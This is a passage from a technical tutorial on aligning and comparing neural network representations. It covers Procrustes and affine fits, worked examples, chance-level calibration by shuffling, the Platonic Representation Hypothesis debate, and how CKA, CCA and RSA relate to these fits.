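An affine fit drops the requirement that the map preserve distances. Setting the derivative of ‖XW − Y‖² to zero gives XᵀXW = XᵀY. If A's states vary in all d directions, the solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, with b = ȳ − x̄W.

Both fits start from XᵀY. The rotation uses the paired directions in U and V but discards the sizes of the singular values. The affine map divides by the variances and covariances of A's states, so it can stretch or shrink each direction by whatever amount best fits B's states.

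Fitting W first and then taking the nearest orthogonal matrix does not, in general, give the best rotation. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared this shortcut with the Procrustes rotation in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*. They trained a classifier on one pretrained network's states and then gave it the mapped states of another. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, the classifier was right 79% of the time with the Procrustes rotation and 57% with the shortcut.

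W also has about twice as many free parameters as R. The first row of R must have length 1, which leaves d − 1 free parameters. The second row must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves d − 2, and so on down to the last row, where only the sign is free. The total is d(d−1)/2, compared with d² for W. The translation adds d parameters to either, and the scale adds one. In two dimensions, R has one parameter, its angle, and W has four.

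Fitting W takes at least d + 1 matched states, because W has d² entries, each state supplies d numbers, and centring uses up one state's worth. With fewer states, many different W usually fit the data perfectly, even if the networks have nothing in common. One convention is to pick the W with the smallest entries overall. Lähner and Moeller do this in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* when they have too few matched states, but say it is unclear whether the resulting map is meaningful.

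Ridge regression deals with this more gracefully. It minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ is a positive number, and the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The penalty shrinks W towards zero, and at W = 0 the map predicts B's mean state for every input. The shrinkage is strongest in the directions where A's states vary least. If the squared values along a principal direction of A sum to v, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficients for that direction by v/(v + λ). The penalty does not favour any axes, because rotating either network's states leaves ‖W‖² unchanged. The researcher has to choose λ using held-out states, because λ = 0 always gives the lowest error on the states used for the fit.

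### Four points, worked in full

Suppose network A visits the states (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), going anticlockwise round a flattened loop. Network B visits (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), going the same way round a circle. Both means are zero, so no translation is needed. The sums of squares are ‖X‖² = 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 and ‖Y‖² = 4, and

XᵀY = [ 4 0 ; 0 2 ].

This matrix is diagonal, so U, V and the best R are all the identity. The singular values are 4 and 2, which gives T = 6 and s = 6/10 = 0.6. The mapped states are (1.2, 0), (0, 0.6), (−1.2, 0) and (0, −0.6). Two are 0.2 away from their matching states and two are 0.4 away, so the mismatch is 2(0.04) + 2(0.16) = 0.4, and R² = 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. The short formula gives the same value, 6²/(10 · 4) = 0.9. Without the scale factor, the mismatch would be 10 + 4 − 12 = 2 and R² would be 0.5.

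For the affine map, XᵀX = [ 8 0 ; 0 2 ], so W = [ 0.5 0 ; 0 1 ]. This halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, which maps the loop exactly onto the circle, so R² is 1. A ridge penalty of λ = 2 would give W = [ 0.4 0 ; 0 0.5 ]. It shrinks the first coefficient by a fifth but the second by half, because A varies less in the second direction, and R² drops to 0.855.

Now let B go round the circle the other way, visiting (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

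XᵀY = [ 4 0 ; 0 −2 ].

The singular values are still 4 and 2, but UVᵀ is now [ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ], a reflection that flips the loop. With reflections allowed, R² is again 0.9. If the researcher forbids them, the sign correction brings R back to the identity and the trace falls to 4 − 2 = 2. The best scale is then 0.2, and R² = 2²/(10 · 4) = 0.1.

The large penalty is specific to two dimensions. If each network had a third unit that always outputs zero, a proper rotation could turn the loop over through the third dimension, as one turns over a coin on a table. The smallest singular value would then be 0, so forbidding reflections would not change the score. In a network with hundreds of units, the smallest singular value is often close to zero, so forbidding reflections seldom changes the score much.

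Finally, put B back to its original direction, turn its circle by 90° and move the centre to (5, −3). B now visits (5, −2), (4, −3), (5, −4) and (6, −3). Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and

XᵀY = [ 0 4 ; −2 0 ] = [ 4 0 ; 0 2 ] [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ].

The singular values are 4 and 2, as before. The fit returns the 90° turn R = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ] and the shift b = (5, −3). The scale, the mismatch and every score stay the same. This holds in general because rotating Y by Q changes XᵀY from UΣVᵀ to UΣ(VᵀQ), which leaves Σ unchanged.

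| B's path | Rotation and scale, no reflections | Rotation and scale, reflections allowed | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same way round as A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Opposite way round | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Same way round, turned and moved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

### When the states leave part of R undetermined

If the states span fewer than d directions, the data don't determine how R acts on the others, and some singular values of XᵀY are zero. If only r are positive, R must match the first r columns of U to the corresponding columns of V, but any orthogonal matching of the remaining d − r columns gives the same trace and so the same score. With reflections allowed, R is unique only if XᵀY has full rank.

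After centring, n states span at most n − 1 directions. With 128 inputs and states of 2,048 numbers, the fit therefore leaves R undetermined on at least 1,921 directions. Of R's 2,096,128 parameters, 1,844,160 (88%) are free.

Myronenko and Song show that if reflections are forbidden, R is still unique when exactly one singular value is zero, because requiring a proper rotation settles the last sign. They also find that R is not unique when UVᵀ is a reflection and the smallest singular value is repeated. This happens, for example, when two networks' trajectories follow identical circles in opposite directions. XᵀY is then [ 2 0 ; 0 −2 ], and a rotation by any angle θ gives a trace of 2cos θ − 2cos θ = 0, so every rotation fits equally badly. If the smallest singular values are close but not equal, R is unique but rounding errors can change it greatly.

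An undetermined R can still give a valid score for the states used in the fit. It can mislead when the researcher interprets R itself or applies it to new states that vary in the missing directions. For example, fitting a separate R at each layer and comparing the matrices is a poor test of whether two transformers are rotated copies of each other, because the matrices could differ only in their arbitrary parts. A better test is to fit one R to several layers together and measure how much the score drops.

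The simplest remedy is to reduce both networks to principal components that the data cover, and to report no map for the rest. Andreella and Finos propose another for brain scans, where a few hundred time points must align around 200,000 locations. They add a multiple of a chosen matrix F to XᵀY before taking the decomposition, which pulls R towards an orientation that the researcher already considers plausible. Setting F to the identity pulls R towards no rotation, which could suit two checkpoints from one training run, because their units probably still correspond. For networks trained separately, there is rarely a reason to prefer any particular orientation.

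### Three or more networks

With several networks, a researcher could fit a rotation to every pair. Ten networks would need 45 fits, and the results need not agree: going from A to B and then from B to C can give a different answer from going directly from A to C. Generalised Procrustes analysis, Gower's extension of the method, instead rotates every network towards a shared average G. For networks X₁, …, X_M, it looks for the rotations R₁, …, R_M and the matrix G that minimise

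‖X₁R₁ − G‖² + … + ‖X_MR_M − G‖².

No formula gives the answer in one step, but each half of the problem is easy once the other is fixed:

1. Centre the matrices, bring them to the same width, and start with one of them as G.
2. Rotate each network onto G with an ordinary Procrustes fit. If X_mᵀG = UΣVᵀ, then R_m = UVᵀ.
3. Replace G with the average of the rotated matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total mismatch stops falling.

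Neither step can increase the mismatch, so it converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value. If the fit includes a scale for each network, the scales need a constraint, because shrinking every network's activations to a point would reduce the mismatch to zero. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by scaling each matrix to a total size of 1 before fitting.

The axes of G are arbitrary. Andreella and Finos prove that applying the same additional rotation to every R_m gives an equally good solution, so only the states' relative positions are meaningful.

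The map from network A to network C is now R_A R_Cᵀ, which goes into the shared space and out again. Going through B gives the same map, because R_BᵀR_B cancels. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* that adding another network takes only one new fit. On the states used for fitting, a map through the shared space can't be more accurate than the direct Procrustes fit, which is by definition the best rotation for that pair, so any improvement must appear on new states. Achara and colleagues tested this on translated TED talks in ten languages, with a separate model for each language. For a sentence in one language, the nearest mapped sentence in another was the right translation 43.3% of the time with the shared space and 43.0% with separate pairwise rotations.

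The shared space helped much more when two models aligned poorly with each other directly. Achara and colleagues took two such image models, trained on different, degraded views of the same pictures. As they added ordinary models to the shared space, a classifier transferred from one of the original two to the other became steadily more accurate.

The method can also measure how reproducible a network's states are. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, retrained networks on resampled data, aligned the results and used their average squared distance from G to measure instability. A small value requires only that the arrangement of the inputs reappear from one run to the next, even if no individual unit does.

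### What the gap between the two scores reveals

On the fitted states, the gap between the affine R² and the rotation R² indicates how far the relationship departs from a rotation. The gap comes mainly from stretching, as with A's loop and B's circle, and from one network lacking a direction that the other has.

A simple case shows how much distortion a given score allows. Suppose A's states vary equally in every direction and B's are exactly XW, where W stretches d perpendicular directions by factors w₁, …, w_d. A rotation with the best scale then gives

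R² = (w₁ + … + w_d)² / (d(w₁² + … + w_d²)).

If half the factors are 1 and half are 2, R² is 0.9, so even an R² of 0.9 can occur when one network stretches half its directions twice as much as the rest. If half are 1 and half are 10, R² is still 0.6. If half are 1 and half are 0, so that B has lost half of A's directions, R² is 0.5.

Fitting the map in both directions separates the two causes. Suppose a network C visits (1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), so that it follows A's first coordinate and does not depend on the second.

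| Pair | Rotation and scale | Affine, from A | Affine, back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (stretched) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C (one direction lost) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

An affine map predicts B and C perfectly from A. It can also recover A from B, because stretching is reversible, but no map from C can recover the coordinate that C lacks. A researcher who fitted only from A would report a perfect score for both pairs. The missing coordinate accounts for 20% of A's variance, so the R² for predicting A from C is 0.8. If it accounted for 1%, the R² would be 0.99, however much A's output depended on it.

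Williams and colleagues object to using regression as a measure of distance, partly because its R² depends on which network is the target. A distance should be the same in both directions, but here the difference between the two R² values is informative.

A rotation with the best scale has the same R² in both directions, because T²/(‖X‖²‖Y‖²) is symmetric in X and Y. The scale is 0.6 from A to B and 6/4 = 1.5 from B to A. These are not reciprocals, since their product is R², which is 0.9. Without a scale factor, the mismatch is 2 in both directions, but R² is 0.5 when B is the target and 0.8 when A is, because A's states have more variance. Papers that report an R² for a rotation therefore need to state whether the fit included a scale and, if not, which network was the target.

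### Choosing between the maps

In some trained networks, a general linear map fits only slightly better than a rotation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites work by Csiszárik and colleagues on image networks trained from different random starts, in which an orthogonal map aligned the later layers as accurately as a general linear one. Lähner and Moeller found a clearer difference in autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. They passed the states of one network to another's decoder and measured the error in the rebuilt images. With ten numbers per state, the error was 0.70 after a rotation and translation and 0.55 after a linear map, compared with 0.51 for an autoencoder with its own decoder. With 150 numbers, the errors were 0.487, 0.474 and 0.472, so allowing stretching reduced the error only slightly in the wider networks.

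Preprocessing can also hide stretching. Maiorca and colleagues' standard procedure divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before rotating and multiplies by the target's standard deviations afterwards, so the map as a whole can stretch individual coordinates. With this procedure, a classifier for 100 kinds of image scored 71% after a rotation and 68% after an affine map, compared with 76% on the states it was trained for. When they instead scaled each state to length 1, the rotation scored 68% and the affine map 69%. The differences between rotation and affine map are small compared with the variation between pairs of networks, so neither result favours one kind of map by much.

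The comparison also depends on how many states there are. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of map to five small language models, four of them transformers, using 128 short texts at a time. They then mapped the states for 32 new texts from one model to another and checked whether each was closest to the other model's state for the same text. At the final layer, this was true for 91% and 93% of states on two sets of texts with rotations into a shared space, and for 82% and 85% with separate linear maps. In the middle layers, the linear maps were much more accurate, at 56–67% against 26–40%.

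The final-layer result does not show that the models' states differ by a rotation. Gabriel and colleagues estimated up to four million parameters for each linear map from 128 texts, without a ridge penalty, but fitted the rotations to only 100 principal components per model. The linear maps may have done worse because they overfitted. The middle-layer result is more informative. The linear maps did better there despite the same disadvantage, so a rotation of the main components must have missed something that a linear map could use, perhaps stretching or directions discarded in the reduction to 100 components. Fitting a linear map with a ridge penalty to the same components would help to distinguish these explanations.

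Williams and colleagues interpolate between a rotation and a general affine map by partially whitening the states before fitting a rotation. They multiply the centred states by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2). Setting α = 1 leaves the states unchanged, while α = 0 whitens them fully, so that the fit tests for affine agreement. Plotting the score against α shows how much stretching the comparison must allow for before the networks agree.

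The choice of map should depend on the claim. A rotation suits claims about the relative distances between inputs, and an affine map suits claims about what a linear readout could recover. Networks with ReLU layers can behave identically and still fail a rotation fit, so the affine score in both directions is more useful for those layers. If the aim is practical, such as finding matching sentences across languages, the best map may be one that distorts distances. In Achara and colleagues' ten-language test, a method based on canonical correlation found the right translation 48.7% of the time, about five percentage points more than any rotation.

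## Checking that the fit beats chance

The formulas for R and W return a best map for any two matrices, and that map can score well even when the states are unrelated. If network B's states are independent of network A's, with d = 100 numbers per state and n = 1,001 matched states, the affine R² averages 0.10. With 512 numbers per state and 513 matched states, it is 1.

### How well unrelated states fit

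Both figures come from the formula d/(n − 1). Each column of Y holds the values of one of B's units across the n inputs. After centring, it is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The columns of X span d of those dimensions, and the affine fit reproduces the part of the vector that lies in their span. If the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, each dimension accounts on average for 1/(n − 1) of its squared length, so the fit reproduces an average of d/(n − 1). When d = n − 1, the columns of X span the whole space and the fit is perfect. The formula does not require Gaussian data, because the average over all reorderings of Y's rows is exactly d/(n − 1) for any states, provided that A's states vary in all d directions.

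A rotation overfits less. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, worked out the chance level for two networks whose activations are independent random signs, +1 or −1. Each entry of XᵀY/n is then an average of n random signs, with mean zero and variance 1/n. The entries are small, but singular values cannot be negative, so the noise adds up in their sum instead of cancelling. When d is large and n is much larger, the singular values of XᵀY/n spread between 0 and 2√(d/n), and their density traces a quarter of a circle. Their mean is

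8/(3π) · √(d/n) ≈ 0.85√(d/n).

There are d singular values, so T/n is about 0.85d√(d/n). Dividing by ‖X‖‖Y‖/n, which equals d here, gives a normalised score T/(‖X‖‖Y‖) of about 0.85√(d/n). Squaring this score gives the R² of a rotation with the best scale, which is about 0.72d/n. With d = 100 and n = 1,001, the score is about 0.27 and R² is about 0.07.

The advantage disappears when each state has many more dimensions than there are states. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, and a rotation can always carry one set of equally spaced points onto another, so the normalised score approaches 1. This may partly explain why Cárdenas Piepereit found a Procrustes score of 0.95 when comparing untrained language models on only a few dozen words.

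### Scoring the map on new states

The simplest protection against a good score by chance is to fit the map on some states and score it on others. The table gives the expected R² for unrelated states with d = 100 and n = 1,001, assuming that each network's states vary equally in all directions and that both networks' states have the same overall size.

| Map | States used for the fit | New states |
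|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Rotation and scale | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Rotation without scale | −0.46 | −1 |

The scores on new states are negative because the map's predictions vary from input to input in ways unrelated to B. Always predicting B's mean state would give an R² of about 0, which is better. A rotation without a scale does worst because it cannot shrink its predictions towards the mean.

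For related networks also, on average, the score on the fitted states is higher than the best map would get with unlimited data, and the score on new states is lower. Plotting both scores against the number of fitted states, n, shows whether there are enough states. If the two curves are far apart at the largest n, the best map's score could be anywhere between them.

The researcher should split the states before estimating anything from them. The means, scales, principal components and outlier thresholds should be computed on the fitting states alone, then applied unchanged to the held-out states. Choosing a ridge penalty or a layer pair requires a third set of states, because the best of many choices will look too good on the states used to select it.

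### Estimating a rotation score from few inputs

Some experiments, especially recordings from animals, cannot include enough inputs. Pospisil and colleagues studied how fast estimates of the ordinary Procrustes distance approach the true value as inputs are added. In the worst case, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. Doubling the number of units requires at least twice as many inputs for the same accuracy, and four times as many are enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

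They also propose a less biased estimate of the sum of singular values, which is the source of the problem. Let C be the true cross-covariance matrix, which XᵀY/n estimates. The traces of CCᵀ, (CCᵀ)² and higher powers are sums of even powers of the singular values. A researcher can estimate these traces without bias by multiplying terms from different inputs, whose noise is independent. A polynomial then converts the traces into an approximate sum of the singular values. More accurate polynomials reduce the bias but increase the variance, and the user sets a limit on the bias.

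Pospisil and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 units from each of two ResNet-50 image classifiers with the same design but different training. They treated the score on 432,064 images as the true value. With few images, the ordinary score was up to three times too high, and the error shrank slowly as they added images. The new estimate was close to the true value on average but varied more between samples.

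The bias also differed between groups of units. Across 1,000 random choices of units, it tended to be smaller when the variance was spread over more directions (a correlation of −0.31). For unrelated networks, the bias grows with the number of directions because the chance score rises, so a simple correction for dimension will not work in general. With few inputs, a difference in score between two pairs of networks may only be a difference in bias.

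Nobody knows the true similarity for recordings from mouse visual cortex, so the estimates were tested on constructed cases with a known answer. Two groups of neurons responding to different images should have a similarity of 0, and the same neurons responding twice to the same images should have a similarity of 1. With 40 neurons and 400 images, the new estimate was correct when the answer was 0, while the ordinary estimate was too high. When the answer was 1, the ordinary estimate was close, but the new one was too low and its confidence interval covered almost the whole range. For two different groups of neurons in the same animal, even about 2,800 images were only enough to narrow the similarity to between roughly 0.25 and 0.75.

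### Comparing the score with shuffled pairs

Formulas for the chance level depend on the score, the preprocessing and the distribution of the states. Shuffling the rows of Y gives a chance level for any score, because it breaks the pairing between the networks but leaves each network's states unchanged. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) developed shuffling into a general correction for two effects that make large networks look alike.

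First, chance similarity grows with network width. Suppose the activation matrices X and Y are independent, and each has n rows and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) then sum on average to d_A·d_B/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the two widths. Many similarity scores start from this matrix, including CKA, which compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. After CKA's normalization, the chance level for two networks of width d is roughly proportional to d/n.

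Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all shuffles. It is √(p_A·p_B)/(n − 1), where p is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the states effectively use. If the variances along a network's principal components are λ₁, λ₂, …, then

p = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio p equals d if all d directions vary equally and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks have a chance CKA of 0.05 if both have p = 50, and 0.39 if both have p = 400. By contrast, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two unrelated networks have in common averages k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of the networks' widths. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 0.01.

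Width also inflates scores between related networks. Gröger and colleagues constructed states whose true CKA is 0.25 when half of each network's variance comes from a shared signal. They proved that the measured CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Their correction works as follows:

1. Compute the score s for the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, recompute the score, and repeat K times to get s₁, …, s_K. For a Procrustes or affine fit, this means fitting a new map after every shuffle.
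3. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1).
4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, usually 0.05.
5. Report the calibrated score max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0), where s_max is the highest possible score.

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of 201 scores. If s is 0.5, τ is 0.2 and s_max is 1, the calibrated score is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In their simulations with independent random states, raw scores such as CKA rose with d/n, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

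The second effect comes from depth, and it appears when researchers report only the best score among all layer pairs. Two unrelated models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, so about 51 of them will pass a 5% test by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs can exceed the average chance score by an amount that grows with √(log M). In simulations with pure noise, the best CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum did not solve the problem.

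The solution is to shuffle before choosing the best layer pair. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering to every layer of network B, finds the best pair again, and records its score. The researcher then follows steps 3 to 5 to compare the best unshuffled score with these shuffled scores. After each shuffle, the researcher also repeats any other choice that depends on the score, such as time-warping or dropping inputs that fit badly.

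### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model had in common. The overlap was larger for better language models.

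The retest used the same kind of data with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. Some models' hidden states had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set with four vision models.

| Score | Before | After |
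|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs still beat chance on both CKA and shared neighbours. The models have some global similarity, but after calibration it no longer clearly rises with capability. A version of CKA sensitive only to very short distances showed no agreement for most pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close those inputs are, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A Procrustes fit depends on distances, so by this account a rising raw Procrustes score is weak evidence of convergence.

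In one of several replies from 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that even the surviving neighbour agreement is coarse. In a set of 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it because the set contains nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, so a score well above chance can reflect very little agreement.

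*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the retest changed two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two models had in common rose with capability even after calibration. When the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours also had to match, the scores dropped and the trend flattened. On this evidence, distances differ between models at both local and global scales.

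Shi and colleagues weaken this result by showing that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour. A minimum spanning tree always contains these links, so the tree measure mostly captures the same information as the local one.

Shi and colleagues also question the retest. Its threshold for the best layer pair depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. If the larger models in a family have a layer whose variance is spread over many directions, that layer raises the threshold for the whole model. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum turned a rising trend with model size (a rank correlation of 0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle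 or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested.

This does not establish global convergence either. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In a third family, BLOOMZ, a different way of normalising the states reversed the trends for both CKA and shared neighbours. The calibration is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all. When comparing how similar models of different sizes are, it is safer to fix the layer pair in advance and report the raw score and threshold alongside the calibrated score.

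### Why trajectories need whole sequences

Shuffling single rows assumes that every pairing of rows would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Trajectories violate this assumption because each state resembles the one before it. Two unrelated trajectories that both drift slowly can look strongly related while they drift.

Suppose the correlation between a unit's values k steps apart is ρ_A^k in network A and ρ_B^k in network B, and let r = ρ_A·ρ_B. The chance variance of each entry of XᵀY is then larger than for independent steps by the factor

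1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95 in both networks, r is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the factor (1 + r)/(1 − r) is about 19.5. A run of 1,000 steps is therefore equivalent to about 1,000/19.5 ≈ 51 independent comparisons.

With ten units in each network, 1,000 independent states would give a rotation R² of about 0.007 by chance. Two unrelated trajectories give about 0.14 because their states are correlated over time. Shuffling single steps destroys this correlation, so the shuffled scores would average about 0.007 and the unrelated trajectories would appear to score twenty times the chance level. With 100 units, the run provides fewer independent comparisons than there are units, so even a very good fit would be weak evidence.

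Holding out random steps fails for the same reason. If step 500 is in the test set while steps 499 and 501 are in the fitting set, the map has been fitted to two states very similar to the one it must predict. The test set has to consist of whole sequences that were not used in the fit.

The shuffling should also move whole sequences, for example by pairing network A's run on the first input sequence with network B's run on the seventh. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle whenever the samples come in groups. It keeps each trajectory smooth and still matches step t in one run with step t in the other, so any agreement that comes only from the passage of time also appears in the shuffled scores. If the sequences differ in length, the researcher has to trim or rescale them first.

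The number of sequences limits how small p can be. Four sequences have only 24 orderings, so p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. A hundred short runs are usually more informative than a single long one. If only one long run exists, the researcher can shift one trajectory in time against the other, moving the steps that run off the end to the start. The shift has to be long enough for the correlation between earlier and later steps to become small. If that correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step, it takes about 60 steps to fall below 0.05. This method also assumes that the run behaves similarly throughout, so it does not suit a trajectory that drifts steadily in one direction.

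For language models, the data should be split by document, because tokens from one passage share a topic and a context. Near-duplicates of a passage belong on the same side of the split as the original. If the trajectory runs over layers, all the layers of a text must stay on the same side too.

### Controls and what each one rules out

Beating a shuffle shows that the match depends on the inputs, but not that the networks learned anything in common.

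| Control | What it rules out if the real score is clearly better |
|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs, with whole sequences kept intact | A flexible map fitting noise, or features common to every sequence |
| Untrained networks of the same designs | Similarity due to the architecture and the inputs |
| A fit to B from the inputs alone | Both networks merely passing on the input |
| A fit to B from the time step or token position alone | Both networks merely tracking time or position |

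A second seed of the same network sets a ceiling instead, by showing how high a score one can reasonably expect.

Untrained networks are a necessary baseline because random weights preserve much of the input. Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But an affine fit between two untrained networks can reach an R² of 1, even on new inputs, which is far above the shuffled scores. This happens if both networks are linear and at least as wide as the input, because each one's states then almost certainly determine the input exactly, making B's states an exact linear function of A's. Random recurrent networks can also resemble trained ones.

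For the time control, the researcher can predict B's state at each step from its average state at that step in the fitting sequences. Suppose this explains 80% of B's variance on new sequences, and adding A's states raises this to 85%. A's states then explain (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 25% of the variance that the time step leaves unexplained, so the match is much weaker than it looks from the R² of 0.85. For a rotation, the researcher can subtract each network's average trajectory and fit what remains. The input control works the same way, but predicts from the current input and perhaps several earlier ones. It removes only what a linear map can recover from these inputs, so two networks that compute the same nonlinear feature will still match, as they should.

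The ceiling matters because a low score can mean either that the networks differ or that the measure is strict. Shi and colleagues compared copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. They enlarged the test set from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, giving the language models the captions. The share of common neighbours stayed almost constant between the Pythia copies but fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models, so using more inputs does not automatically lower the score.

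One way to combine the controls is to report (score − chance)/(ceiling − chance). With a score of 0.6, a chance level of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the result is 0.83, meaning the two networks reach 83% of the above-chance agreement expected from a retrained copy. The ceiling varies with the random seed, so estimating it requires more than one retrained copy.

The ceiling can also depend on the kind of map. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders from different random starts. With plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA, even in the limit of infinite data. The runs reached equally good solutions that differed by an invertible linear map, so an affine fit would match them perfectly but a rotation would not. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the runs agree reliably once they had at least 4,096 training samples. Rotation and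 affine scores therefore need separate ceilings, each measured on copies trained with the same procedure as the networks being compared.

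## How the fit relates to CKA, CCA, RSA and shape distances

Many comparisons of neural networks use a similarity score instead of a fitted map, and different scores can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. For the loop and circle of four points used earlier, the common scores give values ranging from 0 to 1. Yet most of them come from the same matrix as the fits, XᵀY, where X and Y are the centred states.

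### Tables of similarities: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids the problem of mismatched units by comparing inputs instead. For each network, the researcher fills an n × n table with the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, for example the distance between their states. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, traditionally Spearman's, which depends only on the rank order of the entries.

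Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for the same purpose. Its table holds similarities: entry (i, j) of XXᵀ is the dot product of the states for inputs i and j. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of each table:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

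If we read each table as a list of n² numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Statisticians already knew the formula as the RV coefficient. Other versions replace the dot product with a function that gives more weight to nearby pairs, and Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with these in most experiments.

The numerator can also be computed without the tables. Since ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖XᵀY‖², and ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖,

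CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

So comparing how two networks relate the inputs to one another is equivalent to comparing how their units vary together.

### Pairs of directions: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each network's space so that the states projected onto the two directions have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until no directions remain. The score is the average of the correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_d or of their squares.

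CCA first whitens the two sets of states, giving Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so low-variance noise counts as much in the average correlation as the network's main directions.

Two variants are meant to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) applies CCA to only the top principal components, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of each network's variance, often 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the canonical directions but takes a weighted average of their correlations ρ_i. The weights are α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|, where h_i holds network A's states projected onto its i-th canonical direction and x_j holds the activations of A's j-th unit. Directions that account for more of A's activity therefore get more weight.

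Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unchanged by invertible linear maps has the same value whatever the networks' states are, once the networks have at least as many units as there are inputs and their states are linearly independent. The affine fit has the same problem, since it becomes perfect at about that number of units.

### Shape distances and soft matching

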